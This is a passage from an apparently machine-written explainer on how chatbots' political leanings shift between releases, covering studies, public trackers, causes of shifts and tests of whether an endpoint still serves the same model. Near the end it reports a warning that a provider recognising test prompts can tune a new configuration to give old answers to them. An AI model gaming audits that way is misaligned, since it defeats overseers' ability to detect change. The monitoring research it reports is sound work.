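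The rerun also shows that the ranking of two models can depend on the test. Grok 4.3 beat Claude Opus 4.7 on Phan and colleagues' Helpfulness Consistency, 71.5% to 64.3%, but scored far lower on Anthropic's test. Grok may have been more helpful on average but shared its help less equally, and differences in the requests may also have contributed. Anyone who reports that Grok is "more consistent" or "less even-handed" than Claude should therefore name the test.

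### How a left-leaning chatbot can still have moved right

In June 2026 The Washington Post asked six chatbots about contested political questions and classified the arguments in their answers. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and only one answer was exclusively right-leaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) summarises the same test and also reports that ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini presented both sides.

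This result doesn't refute the studies that found a shift to the right, because the Post tested each chatbot at a single point in time. Its figures show where GPT-5.5 stood, not how it differed from earlier versions. In Weber and colleagues' study, GPT-4 scored 1.19 points to the right of GPT-3.5 but was still more than five points left of centre. If GPT-4 had only softened its answers, a test that counted which side each answer supported would have recorded no change.

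The studies also cover different models. Liu and colleagues stopped at GPT-4 and Aksoy and colleagues at GPT-5.2, so neither study shows how GPT-5.5 compares with its predecessors. OpenAI's models could have moved right for several releases and then left again. To find out, the Post would have needed to ask GPT-5.2 the same questions in the same way.

The 80% figure also depends on the format. According to AInauten's online summary, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), the Post used the API and limited answers to 30 words. That leaves little room for a counterargument, and a user who asks ChatGPT the same question will usually get a longer reply. A critic on the forum LessWrong argues in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* that the Post's method "doesn't hold up". But the word limit can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini usually included both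 sides under the same limit. The test is reasonable evidence of how GPT-5.5 answers when it has little space, but weaker evidence of how it answers in a normal conversation.

Other methods also place GPT-5.5 on the left. Phan and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of US policy proposals from a set of 136, then placed the models on a scale alongside American politicians. On the main axis, GPT-5.5 scored −8.0, close to Joe Biden at −9.4. Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0, Grok 4.3 +3.0 and Donald Trump +9.7. A language model simulated the politicians' preferences, so the distances are approximate. GPT-5.5 was much further from the centre than Grok 4.3 on this scale but did better on both consistency scores.

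The evidence on Grok's position is mixed. The Decoder reports that even chatbots marketed as conservative leaned left in the Post's test. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. This agrees with Phan and colleagues' policy scale. The Post's questions, its word limit or the version of Grok it tested could explain the difference.

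Forum AI's result for Gemini may be compatible with the Post's, because the two measured different things. Forum AI described the direction of the answers it considered biased, while the Post reported how often Gemini gave both sides. Gemini could usually give both sides and still lean left when it doesn't.

### What changed between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Joan Timoneda compares two Grok releases on a single issue, abortion, and measures separately which users got an answer and what the answer said. In each scripted conversation, a user first revealed liberal, undecided or conservative views on abortion, then asked whether it should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each of five identities, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5.5 scored the answers that took a position from 0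 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

Grok 3, tested in February 2026, almost never took a position until the user had pressed twice. After that, it took a position mainly with liberals, doing so for 56% of strongly liberal users and 68% of moderately liberal ones. Its answers leaned toward the user's own views, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. It took a position with strong conservatives only twice, and both answers scored 0.

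Grok 4.3, tested in July, took positions earlier. It gave 34% of strongly liberal users a position at the first question. By the second press, it was answering 62% of moderate conservatives and 32% of strong conservatives. The larger change was in its answers to liberals. Its answers to strong liberals averaged 4.7 at the first question and 3.9 after the second press, which is slightly on the restrictive side of the midpoint. It still moved towards conservative users, with averages of 3.58 for moderate conservatives and 0.83 for strong ones.

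On abortion, the newer release of Grok stopped agreeing with liberal users but still agreed with conservative ones. "Grok moved right on abortion" is a fair summary of the answers liberals got. It is less accurate for moderate conservatives, who received answers averaging 3.58, up from 1.9, although more of them got an answer from the newer release. These averages cover only the conversations in which Grok took a position, and the mix of those conversations differed between releases.

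An ordinary bias score would show almost none of this. If every refusal counts as a 5, the average for all users falls from 5.10 for Grok 3 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3. That is a shift of only 0.38 on a ten-point scale, even though the typical answer to a strongly liberal user fell by about five points.

Timoneda had not preregistered the Grok 3 data. Preregistration means publishing the questions, scoring and main analyses before collecting the data, so that researchers can't choose the comparison with the most striking result. He registered the main study on 2 July 2026, five months after testing Grok 3. By the time he made the comparison, he could no longer question Grok 3, and he took the earlier conversations from his archive. He used the same script and judge for both releases, which removes two common sources of false shifts, but he could have decided to make the comparison after seeing the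 older data. His result therefore deserves less confidence than the preregistered parts of the study.

The February archive also contains no conversations in which the user asked about abortion without first revealing a view, so it can't show whether Grok's default answer changed. Timoneda's two rounds also skip several releases. In Phan and colleagues' series, Grok's average consistency score rose from 54.4% for Grok 3 to 67.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, then fell to 60.1% for Grok 4.2 and 48.4% for Grok 4.3. If the abortion answers followed a similar pattern, much of the change may have come in the last one or two releases. Only saved answers from the releases in between could confirm that.

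### Which findings can be compared

Comparisons between releases are safest within one study, where the questions, prompts and scoring stay the same. Studies that agree on the direction of a shift can support each other, but the difference between a score in one study and a score in another is not a reliable measure of change. *Changing Tunes* followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks and found a small rightward drift that often coincided with new releases. It measured that drift on its own 200 questions, so the size of the drift can't be compared directly with scores from other studies.

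| Source | Releases | Finding | What it can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4 closer to the centre, still left | Direction only, with Liu and colleagues |
| Liu and colleagues | Versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Later versions further right, still left | Direction only, with Weber and colleagues |
| Aksoy and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | Newer models less left-leaning | Levy Yeyati and colleagues, after rescoring the neutral answers |
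| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 furthest left | Its own scores in the same language |
| Phan and colleagues, consistency scores | GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok releases | Scores rise and fall, with no left–right direction | Its own series with the same judge |
| OpenAI's evaluation | GPT-5 and earlier models | About 30% less bias in GPT-5 | OpenAI's own results with the same prompts and grader |
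| Anthropic's even-handedness test | Several companies' models | Outside rerun: about 90% for Claude, GPT and Gemini, 53% for Grok 4.3 | Other rounds with the same requests and judge |
| The Washington Post's test | One release per chatbot, June 2026 | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% of GPT-5.5's answers | Other chatbots in the same test, but no earlier release |
| *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* | Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.3 stopped agreeing with liberals on abortion | The same script and judge, for the same kind of user |

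## Following a live service day by day and week by week

Comparing two releases shows that a chatbot's answers changed at some point between the tests, which may be months apart. Timoneda questioned Grok in February and July 2026, and xAI released several versions in between. A monitor who asks the same questions every day can date a change and see whether it lasts. Daily testing also picks up unannounced changes, which a researcher who waits for the next release will probably miss.

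The interval between tests limits what a monitor can catch. If a chatbot behaves unusually for five days in a row and then returns to normal, a weekly test has a five-in-seven chance of falling on one of those days. Even then, the monitor gets a single odd result that looks like noise, whereas daily tests would give five.

Running 200 questions once a day costs the same as running them seven times every Monday, so a monitor can test daily without spending more. With a run-to-run spread of 0.6 on a scale from −1 to +1, comparing one full week with the next would usually detect an average shift of about 0.06 on those questions. Comparing one day with the next would usually detect only shifts of about 0.17 or more, so smaller ones take a week or two to detect.

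### Twelve models during the 2024 election

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) queried 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. Eight had no web access: three Claude models, four GPT models and Gemini 1.0 Pro. A ninth, from the search company Perplexity, searched the web by itself. The other three were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro again, with added software that let them search Google.

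Cen and colleagues wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 forms, once as written and 21 times with an added phrase such as "I am a Republican" or "Explain your reasoning". They added 32 control questions to the resulting 12,606 prompts. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* reports a total of more than 16 million answers. The researchers spent $33,482, plus $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google. Including the credits, each answer cost less than 0.3 cents on average.

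The researchers used the API because most chatbot apps limited the number of questions and adapted to past conversations. Avoiding both problems in the apps would have meant opening new accounts every day.

The questions fall into three types:

| Type of question | Number | Example | What a changed answer could reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-insensitive ("endogenous") | 158 | The debate around healthcare in the US before 2024 | The model or the software around it |
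| Event-sensitive ("exogenous") | 415 | Which candidate voters believe will handle the economy best | The model, the software or the news |
| Control ("baseline") | 32 | Problems in mathematics, general knowledge and medicine | A general change, unrelated to the election |

If only the event-sensitive answers change in a model with web search, the news is the likely cause. If the event-insensitive answers change too, the service itself has probably changed. A model without web access can't retrieve news, so any lasting change in its answers must come from the provider or from the monitor's own software.

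The design is weaker than it looks from the numbers because, to save money, the researchers asked some questions only once a week, including all the control questions and the 113 event-insensitive questions about the models' own policies and habits. The daily series therefore included 45 event-insensitive questions but no controls. At the study's average cost per answer, asking the controls every day would have added only about $100.

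### Measuring change in free text

Nobody can read 16 million answers, so Cen and colleagues turned each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each model and question, they averaged the embeddings from all the days and measured how far each day's answer was from that average:

$$d_t = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{e}_t \cdot \bar{\mathbf{e}}}{\lVert \mathbf{e}_t \rVert \, \lVert \bar{\mathbf{e}} \rVert}$$

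Here **e**ₜ is the embedding of the answer on day *t*, and **ē** is the average embedding. The cosine distance between them is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The researchers used only the plain form of each question, averaged the distances over each group of questions, and plotted the averages by date. A lasting change usually appears as a step in the line.

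The measure records how unusual an answer is, not its political direction. An answer can become unusual by moving left or right, getting shorter or adding an apology. In early September, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to a question about how men and women would vote started to open with "I apologize". It declined to give percentages both before and after the change. Such rewording changes the distance just as a change of opinion would, so somebody has to read or score the answers from before and after a step to find out whether it is political.

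The average also includes the changed answers, so measuring distance from it can hide a change. For example, a model might give one answer until a certain day and a slightly different one afterwards, with a cosine distance of 0.10 between the two. If the change comes on 3 September, day 43 of 113, the distance from the average falls from 0.040 to 0.014. If it comes exactly halfway through, both answers are 0.025 from the average, so the distance doesn't change. A monitor can avoid this by comparing each day with a fixed reference period, such as the first two weeks. This also works during the study, whereas the overall average isn't known until the end.

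### The steps of September and October 2024

Cen and colleagues identify three dates on which answers changed and stayed changed, but they can explain only the last. Between 2 and 3 October, OpenAI switched the floating name gpt-4o from the version dated 13 May to the one dated 6 August, and the change appears only in GPT-4o's answers. Comparing the two dated versions could have shown how they differed, but not that users of the floating name began getting the newer one about eight weeks after the date on its label.

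The answers of several Claude and GPT models changed abruptly on 3 September. The change was prominent in answers to questions about predictions and exit polls, but not in answers about the election process. Cen and colleagues could not explain it from what they knew about model updates.

Two competing companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day by coincidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku were also dated versions in this study, so their weights should not have changed. The cause could therefore be the researchers' own software, though Cen and colleagues do not draw this inference. According to a footnote, their Perplexity model also changed on 3 September, from llama-3.1-sonar-large-32k-online to llama-3.1-sonar-large-128k-online. Somebody probably edited the querying code to make that switch, and the same edit could have altered something the other models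 shared, such as the system prompt.

Some of their other results fit this explanation. The versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search ran through different software, and neither shows the September step. But the researchers cut off every answer at 128 tokens, so many of the search versions' answers ended before reaching the point. Those answers looked alike from day to day, which could have hidden a step. Gemini 1.0 Pro is harder to explain, because it ran through the same software as the other models without web access but shows no step. Its answers fluctuated more than those of some other models, so a small step might not stand out. The version history of the researchers' code would probably settle the question.

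The concentration of changes in predictions and exit polls could reflect new election safeguards, which Cen and colleagues mention as a possible cause of such changes, or almost any other disturbance, such as a reworded system prompt. A request to predict an exit poll has many acceptable answers, so a disturbance would change responses to it more than responses to a question with one right answer, such as the date of the election.

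The third date, 24 September, is just as puzzling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had described its forecast of Kamala Harris's exit-poll rating as "net unfavorable", but that day it referred instead to the challenges she faced in public perception. A day later, an answer about voting by income, which had previously been only a refusal to predict, also included a statement that lower-income voters may lean Democratic. Cen and colleagues call these changes mild but say that similar ones persist across questions. Two examples are far too few to establish a political shift, even if the first might seem kinder to Harris.

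Between the steps, the answers fluctuated from day to day, even at a temperature of zero and without web access. Cen and colleagues consider these fluctuations unexplained because they assume that a temperature of zero removes the model's own randomness. But rounding differences on the provider's servers can cause such fluctuations even without a hidden update.

### Which candidate gained?

One part of the study does compare candidates over time. The researchers asked which candidate was the most "trustworthy", "divisive" and so on, and had GPT-4o mini score how strongly each answer pointed to Donald Trump, Harris or Joe Biden. They compared the two weeks up to Harris's nomination on 5 August with the 14 weeks after it. Biden's share fell on nearly every trait. Harris gained most of what he lost on "charismatic" and "compassionate", while Trump gained most of what he lost on "competent" and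 "trustworthy".

This does not necessarily mean that the models became more favorable to Trump. The three shares always add up to 100, so when Biden's share fell, at least one of the others had to rise. The figures also average models with and without web access, and on every trait more than 40% of the total score went to "other" or "unsure". Cen and colleagues do not claim that the nomination caused the changes.

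The researchers also tried to work out which candidate each model expected to win. Most models refused to say, so they compared each model's exit-poll predictions for all voters with its predictions for each candidate's supporters. According to MIT CSAIL, GPT-4o's answers about taxes and inflation implied that Trump's supporters were more typical of all voters, while its answers about education and immigration implied that Harris's were. If a monitor used this method and changed the mix of topics, the results could shift even if the model stayed the same.

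### Thirty-six weeks and a small move to the right

*Changing Tunes* measured left-right leaning directly. Each week for 36 weeks, it put 200 questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The questions were based on real regulatory changes and covered 12 political topics. The answers generally stayed neutral but moved increasingly to the right, and they shifted more on some topics and in some models than in others. The abstract calls the shifts "small overall" but gives no figure, so it is evidence of their direction but not their size.

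The models also hedged more over time. This could explain part of the rightward movement if the answers started slightly left of centre and the scoring counted hedged answers as neutral.

The shifts often coincided with new releases, which suggests that the providers' updates were a cause. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the providers released updates. If a company updated its models in one week out of four, a quarter of randomly timed shifts would fall in a release week. A convincing test would compare the average change in weeks with and without a release.

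### Thirty days in the consumer apps

Vasilyev's study of consumer apps in September and October 2026 shows how much can change in a month. It collected 16,500 judgments from five chatbot configurations, which scored each presidential action from −5 to +5 for its long-term effect on the United States and each hypothetical reform from 1 to 5.

All five chatbots ranked the presidents in the same order. Across the five, Barack Obama's actions averaged +2.65, Biden's +2.04, Trump's first-term actions −0.67 and his second-term actions −2.95. Claude Opus 5, one of the systems tested, had helped choose the actions, so the averages are doubtful evidence of the chatbots' politics. They are more useful as a stable baseline, since a change in the service might shift them.

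Two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for Claude and Gemini and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on different days differed more, partly because Vasilyev shuffled the list each day. But for every configuration except Mistral, answers 25 days apart differed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points, only 0.06 to 0.14 more than answers one day apart. That was less than the difference between models on the same day, which was 0.67 to 0.88 points, leaving aside the two settings of Opus.

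Against this steady background, Vasilyev found three changes in the services:

| Service | Dates in 2026 | What changed in the answers | Trace outside the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18–21 and 23–24 September | Longer comments; reforms rated less beneficial and less contested | A different knowledge cutoff when asked, but nothing in the interface |
| Mistral | From 27 September | Milder scores, lower confidence, much longer comments | A renamed option, then the loss of the separate "Think" option |
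| Claude Opus 5 | 15, 16, 18, 19 and 21 September | More zero scores, lower confidence, more words of doubt | None |

Vasilyev found the Sonnet episode because he asked the Claude models for their knowledge cutoff every day. On the six days when Sonnet answered "August", its comments averaged 82.5 characters, against 71.0 on the days when it answered "January". It also scored 4.6% of the presidential actions as zero, compared with 2.1% on the "January" days. The size of its action scores hardly changed, so a monitor tracking only the average would have seen little. On 22 September, in the middle of the episode, Sonnet answered "January" again, and its comment length returned to its usual level for that day, as did its ratings of how contested the reforms were.

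To test whether this was chance, Vasilyev considered all 475,020 ways of choosing six days out of 29. Fewer than one in 10,000 gave as large a difference in comment length. The test is convincing partly because Vasilyev picked the six days using the model's descriptions of itself, not by searching the scores for unusual days.

There was no such clue with Opus. Its reported cutoff stayed at May 2026 and its comments kept their usual length, but its confidence fell by about half a point. Both effort settings moved together, so the cause was not a fault in just one of them. Vasilyev had picked the five days by looking at the scores, so testing only those days would have been unfair. He instead compared all nine days before the release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September with all the days from then on. Even with four ordinary days in the first group, 11 of the 12 differences were statistically significant.

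The two Claude episodes overlapped on 18, 19 and 21 September, and both models behaved normally on the 22nd. Anthropic may have been changing something that affected both, but the symptoms differed, and Sonnet's symptoms returned on the 23rd. Gemini and the other chatbots received the same prompts throughout, so Vasilyev's procedure probably did not cause these changes.

Weekly testing could easily have missed the Opus and Sonnet episodes. Testing only on Sundays or only on Thursdays would have missed the first completely, and testing only on Tuesdays would have missed the second.

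A narrower question set could also have made the change in Opus look like a partisan shift. Opus's scores moved towards zero for all four administrations, meaning it had become more neutral about both parties. A monitor who asked only about Trump's actions would have seen less negative scores and might have reported a move to the right, while one who asked only about Obama's and Biden's would have seen less positive scores and might have reported a move to the left.

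### Telling a step change from gradual drift

Mistral's change is a clear example of a step. The average absolute value of its action scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its confidence in them fell from 4.05 to 2.92. On five of the eight measures Vasilyev compared, the ranges of daily values before and after the switch did not overlap. The new level lasted until the end of the study. Mistral's two daily runs also agreed more closely with each other, and its action scores moved 40% closer to the average of the other chatbots.

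Yet one of Vasilyev's charts makes the same event look gradual. It plots the average difference between answers against the number of days separating them, and Mistral's line climbs from 0.67 to about 1.0. Pairs of days that are further apart are more likely to span the switch. Only one of the 29 pairs one day apart spans it, compared with half of the pairs ten days apart and all pairs at least 16 days apart. Vasilyev points out that most of the rise comes from the single step. Plotting the daily scores by date avoids the problem.

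A straight trend line can mislead in the same way. Suppose a chatbot scores −0.40 every week for six weeks, then −0.30 every week for the next six. A line fitted to these 12 scores rises by about 0.14 over the period, although the score rose by only 0.10. Extending the line also predicts a further move to the right next week, although the chatbot moved once and then stayed put. Before describing a trend, a monitor should check whether two flat levels fit the scores better than a slope. A break date chosen after looking at the results needs a stricter test than one fixed in advance.

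A sudden step and a gradual drift have different likely causes. The monitor can compare the date of a step with release notes and with changes to their own software. Gradual drift is more likely to come from a slow change in what web search returns, or from many small updates. Slow drift would be surprising in a dated version without web search, since nobody is retraining it.

Some sudden changes look gradual when a monitor averages many accounts. According to the release notes that Vasilyev cites, Mistral moved its users to the new system in phases from 14 September. His single account changed overnight. The average for a panel of users who migrated on different days would have shifted over days or weeks, even though each account changed suddenly. Panels should therefore keep a separate series for every account. The same applies to averages over several companies' chatbots, where small steps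 at different releases can look like one steady drift.

### Public trackers

A few projects publish their monitoring, so anyone can look up a chatbot's past answers. The best known for political scores is probably TrackingAI, a site run by the television producer Maxim Lott. According to an earlier version of the site, it quizzed chatbots every day. TrackingAI uses the Political Compass Test, with a prompt that asks for one of the four options and encourages a justification of two to five sentences. Lott explains in *About TrackingAI* that the site shows monthly averages and the latest results, and visitors can search the individual answers.

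The site's handling of refusals is a serious weakness for detecting shifts. Lott, in *Frequently Asked Questions*, says the site asks a refused question ten times. If the chatbot keeps refusing, the site marks the refusal but scores the most recent answer it has on record. A new version that refused every question could therefore keep its predecessor's place on the compass indefinitely. The site publishes the number of refused questions and leaves reused answers out of its "question of the day" comparison. Anyone who uses its scores to claim that a chatbot has or hasn't moved should check the number of refusals first.

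Monthly averages also blur the date of a change. If a chatbot changes mid-month, that month's average falls about halfway between the old and new positions, and the next month's average appears to continue the move. Lott found in his original 2023 assessment, which the site now keeps as historical context, that every major chatbot was economically left-wing and relatively libertarian on social questions. Claude was among the most moderate, and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, was among the furthest left.

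The Trakkr Bias Index, published by a company, records refusals and hedging separately from the side an answer takes. For its June 2026 reading, Trakkr (2026) asked six models 61 questions 12 times each with web search off, and released all 4,392 answers. One reading can't show a shift, but later readings can be compared with the published answers.

AI Watchman, the refusal tracker that Metaxa helped to build, has a public website with charts for 52 categories of social issues. Dai and colleagues say it runs biweekly, while Metaxa and Engler say weekly. The tracker tests OpenAI's models, OpenAI's separate moderation filter, and DeepSeek in English and Chinese. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, as OpenAI had said it would. DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI's systems, refused many passages on subjects that are sensitive in China.

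Refusals are rare in this test, at 1.2% to 3.9% of passages depending on the model. The average category has about 60 passages, so a 2% rate means roughly one refusal per category, and a few more refusals would look like a dramatic rise on a chart. Metaxa and Engler therefore write only that GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel "may have substantially increased" in August 2025. Retesting the affected passages several times on the day a rise appears would show whether it was real.

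SpeechMap, created by a developer known online as xlr8harder, also tracks refusals, but it asks models to write contentious material instead of repeating encyclopedia text. According to dev.ua's *Developer creates test to “assess freedom of speech” in AI chatbots*, an AI judge records whether a model fulfils each request, evades it or refuses. In SpeechMap's early results, OpenAI's models had become more reluctant to answer political prompts over time.

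SpeechMap's results for xAI include a rare case in which outsiders learned why a score changed. xAI's models usually scored above 90%, but SpeechMap gave the newly released grok-4-fast about 78%. Someone at xAI then asked for a retest, after the company had changed the system prompt to reduce refusals. The new prompt raised the score from 77.5% to 94.1% with reasoning on and from 77.9% to 97.9% with it off, while the model name stayed the same. The episode shows that a company may adjust its product in response to a public score, in which case later results partly reflect the tracker's own influence.

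The problem returned with a later model, Grok 4.20, but only with reasoning off. The model scored 62.6% in that mode and 98.2% with reasoning on, so someone who tested only the reasoning mode would have missed the problem. Mistral also overtook xAI at the top of the company ranking. In the same update, SpeechMap announced that it had changed its AI judge and published an analysis of the effect, which readers need before they compare scores from before and after the change.

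## Working out what caused a shift

SpeechMap learned why its Grok scores rose when someone at xAI got in touch. Most monitors get no such message. They know that the answers shifted and when, and they have to find observations that fit one possible cause and not the others.

| Possible cause | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|
| New weights | The old and new dated versions, tested side by side with the same prompt and judge, differ by about as much as the shift |
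| System prompt | An unchanged dated version reproduces the shift when the monitor adds the new prompt, and loses it when they restore the old one |
| Routing | The answers look like a blend of two known models, and choosing the model by hand removes the shift |
| Filters | Refusals rise, often in identical stock wording, while the answers that still get through stay the same |
| Search results | The shift disappears with search off, and one company's chatbot cites different outlets while its rivals' answers stay put |
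| World events | Several companies' chatbots with search move together, but only on event-sensitive questions |
| AI judge | Saved answers from earlier rounds get different scores when the judge rescores them |
| Monitor's own software | Unrelated models, including dated versions, change on the day somebody edits the code, and running the old code brings the old answers back |

It makes sense to check the judge and the software first, because the monitor controls both. In the 2024 election study, rerunning the old code soon after the sudden shift on 3 September might have explained it.

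Routing is harder to recognise, because it can imitate a small change in the weights. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, study resellers that may secretly swap in cheaper models. If a share π of requests goes to another model, the answers follow a mixture of the two:

$$P_{\text{seen}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{usual}} + \pi\,P_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose a chatbot's usual model gives a left-leaning answer to one question 80% of the time and another model does so 40% of the time. If a quarter of requests go to the other model, the monitor sees 70%. The monitor can't tell from one question whether the company rerouted requests or retrained the usual model. But if the company routes requests at random, the same 25% share applies to every question, so the result for a question on which the models differ by only eight points should move by two. Miao and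 colleagues look for the other model and the share of requests sent to it that best fit all the answers together. The method worked well in simulations, but it assumes that routing doesn't depend on the question, which would be false if a company sent only political questions to a particular model.

Routing can also go wrong by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

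Providers' technical labels are of limited help in explaining a shift. OpenAI's API has returned a code, called the system fingerprint, that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. The four dated versions returned between 37 and 163 different codes each. Because the code changes so often, a new one on the day of a political shift is little evidence of what caused it. The codes did show which dated version the floating name gpt-4o pointed to, since it shared 121 codes with the August 2024 version and none with the two other dated versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI is phasing the code out, and its newer API doesn't return it.

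### Splitting one shift into parts

A monitor who has used several routes to the same company's model can compare them to narrow down the cause. Suppose they ask 200 questions 20 times each, at the start and end of a month, and score the answers from −1 (left) to +1 (right). These results are invented:

| Route | Shift to the right over the month |
|---|---|
| Dated version, API | 0.01 |
| Floating name, API | 0.12 |
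| Consumer app | 0.20 |

The dated version kept the same weights, so its shift shows how much noise, a changed judge or the monitor's API code could have contributed. With the run-to-run spread of 0.6 used earlier, the 95% interval for that shift is about −0.02 to 0.04, so these causes explain little of the remaining shift.

The floating name moved 0.11 further than the dated version. Both went through the same code and the same judge, so the likeliest explanation is that the company pointed the name at a new model. The app moved another 0.08. That gap points to what the app adds, such as its system prompt, filters, memory and web search. The parts add up to the whole:

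$$0.20 = 0.01 + 0.11 + 0.08$$

Each gap has a margin of error of about 0.04 on these 200 questions. With five runs per question instead of 20, the margin would be 0.07, and the 0.08 gap would be barely distinguishable from zero.

The parts always add up to the total because each is calculated by subtraction, but they may not measure what they appear to. The floating name and the app may use different models. Testing the dated version also can't show whether the judge misreads the new model's style.

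The 0.08 gap could also appear without the company editing anything in the app, because an old system prompt may have more effect on a new model. To check, the monitor can run the old and new models with and without the published prompt. If the prompt moves the old model 0.02 to the right and the new one 0.10, the new weights and an unchanged prompt account for the whole gap.

Now suppose that a rival company's app moved 0.09 to the right in the same month. The two companies are more likely to have been exposed to the same news than to have rewritten their prompts in the same direction at the same time. If the news moved both apps by 0.09, the first company's own share of the shift is 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11. The model update already accounts for all of that, so none is left to attribute to a new prompt or new filters. The subtraction assumes that the news affected both apps equally, and they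 may well search differently. Even so, the monitor can no longer say that the company changed its app. Repeating the test with search off, or looking only at event-insensitive questions, might restore that conclusion.

The case for a model update is stronger, because the model behind the floating name had no web search. It would weaken if the rival's API model, also without search, had moved by 0.09. In that case, news could not have reached either model, but both companies might have released updates that month, or the judge might be scoring some habit of newer models as right-leaning.

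### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Statisticians have developed tests for the narrower question of whether a model has changed at all. Gao, Liang and Guestrin started this line of work with *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which examined whether companies that host Meta's open Llama models serve the weights Meta released. The same test can check whether an endpoint (an address that accepts requests for a model) has changed since an earlier date.

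The tester sends the same prompts to both endpoints and collects several answers to each. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia text, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both had the same token. With samples A and B, the test statistic is

$$D = \bar{k}_{AA} + \bar{k}_{BB} - 2\,\bar{k}_{AB}$$

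Here k̄ is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt, which may be both from A, both from B, or one from each. If the endpoints behave identically, answers from different samples are as similar, on average, as answers from the same sample, and D is close to zero. Shuffling the answers between the samples many times shows how large D gets by chance.

The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting distortions such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark, using an average of ten answers per prompt. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints. Testing each endpoint cost less than a dollar.

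A later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), reports that the test usually missed compression in smaller models. The test could also raise a false alarm when two hosts ran the same model with different software. For open models, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers an alternative that works better when a host swaps the model for only some requests.

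Another successor, described in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), is cheaper to run. It sends only the letter "x" and records the probabilities that the model assigns to its first token. This can detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, including one in Grok 4 and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. But fewer than a quarter of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the test needs.

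The method in the 2026 study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the text of a model's answers. It looks for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first tokens, because a tiny change in the weights can then change which token is more likely. Eight of 53 endpoints changed within 23 days. One of these changes matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different one.

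Miao and colleagues ask models to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices helps to tell them apart. An audit takes 250 requests, which cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced.

None of these tests measures a model's politics. A model's reaction to the letter "x" can reveal that something changed, but D measures only the size of the change, not its direction, and the change may have nothing to do with opinions. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that the change occurred because a machine had failed and the company had moved to another hardware supplier.

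The tests can't identify the type of change either. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a swapped model from added search, tools or other changes in the service. Some models also failed the test after small changes to their settings, even though their weights were the same.

With political prompts, the test would show that the political answers had changed, but not in which direction. If the tester replaced the token-by-token comparison with a left–right score, the test would become the ordinary comparison of two rounds.

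Same-model tests are most useful when run alongside the political questions. If the political score and a same-model test both change on the same day, the model or the software that runs it is a likely cause. If the score changes but a same-model test on the same endpoint shows no change, the judge is worth rechecking. A test of the API would not detect a shift confined to the app. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider that recognises the test prompts can hide a change by adjusting a new configuration to give the old answers to them.

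### What open models show about training

If the evidence suggests that the model has new weights, the monitor will want to know what in the training changed the answers. Companies with closed models rarely disclose this, so the best evidence comes from open models that researchers can train themselves.

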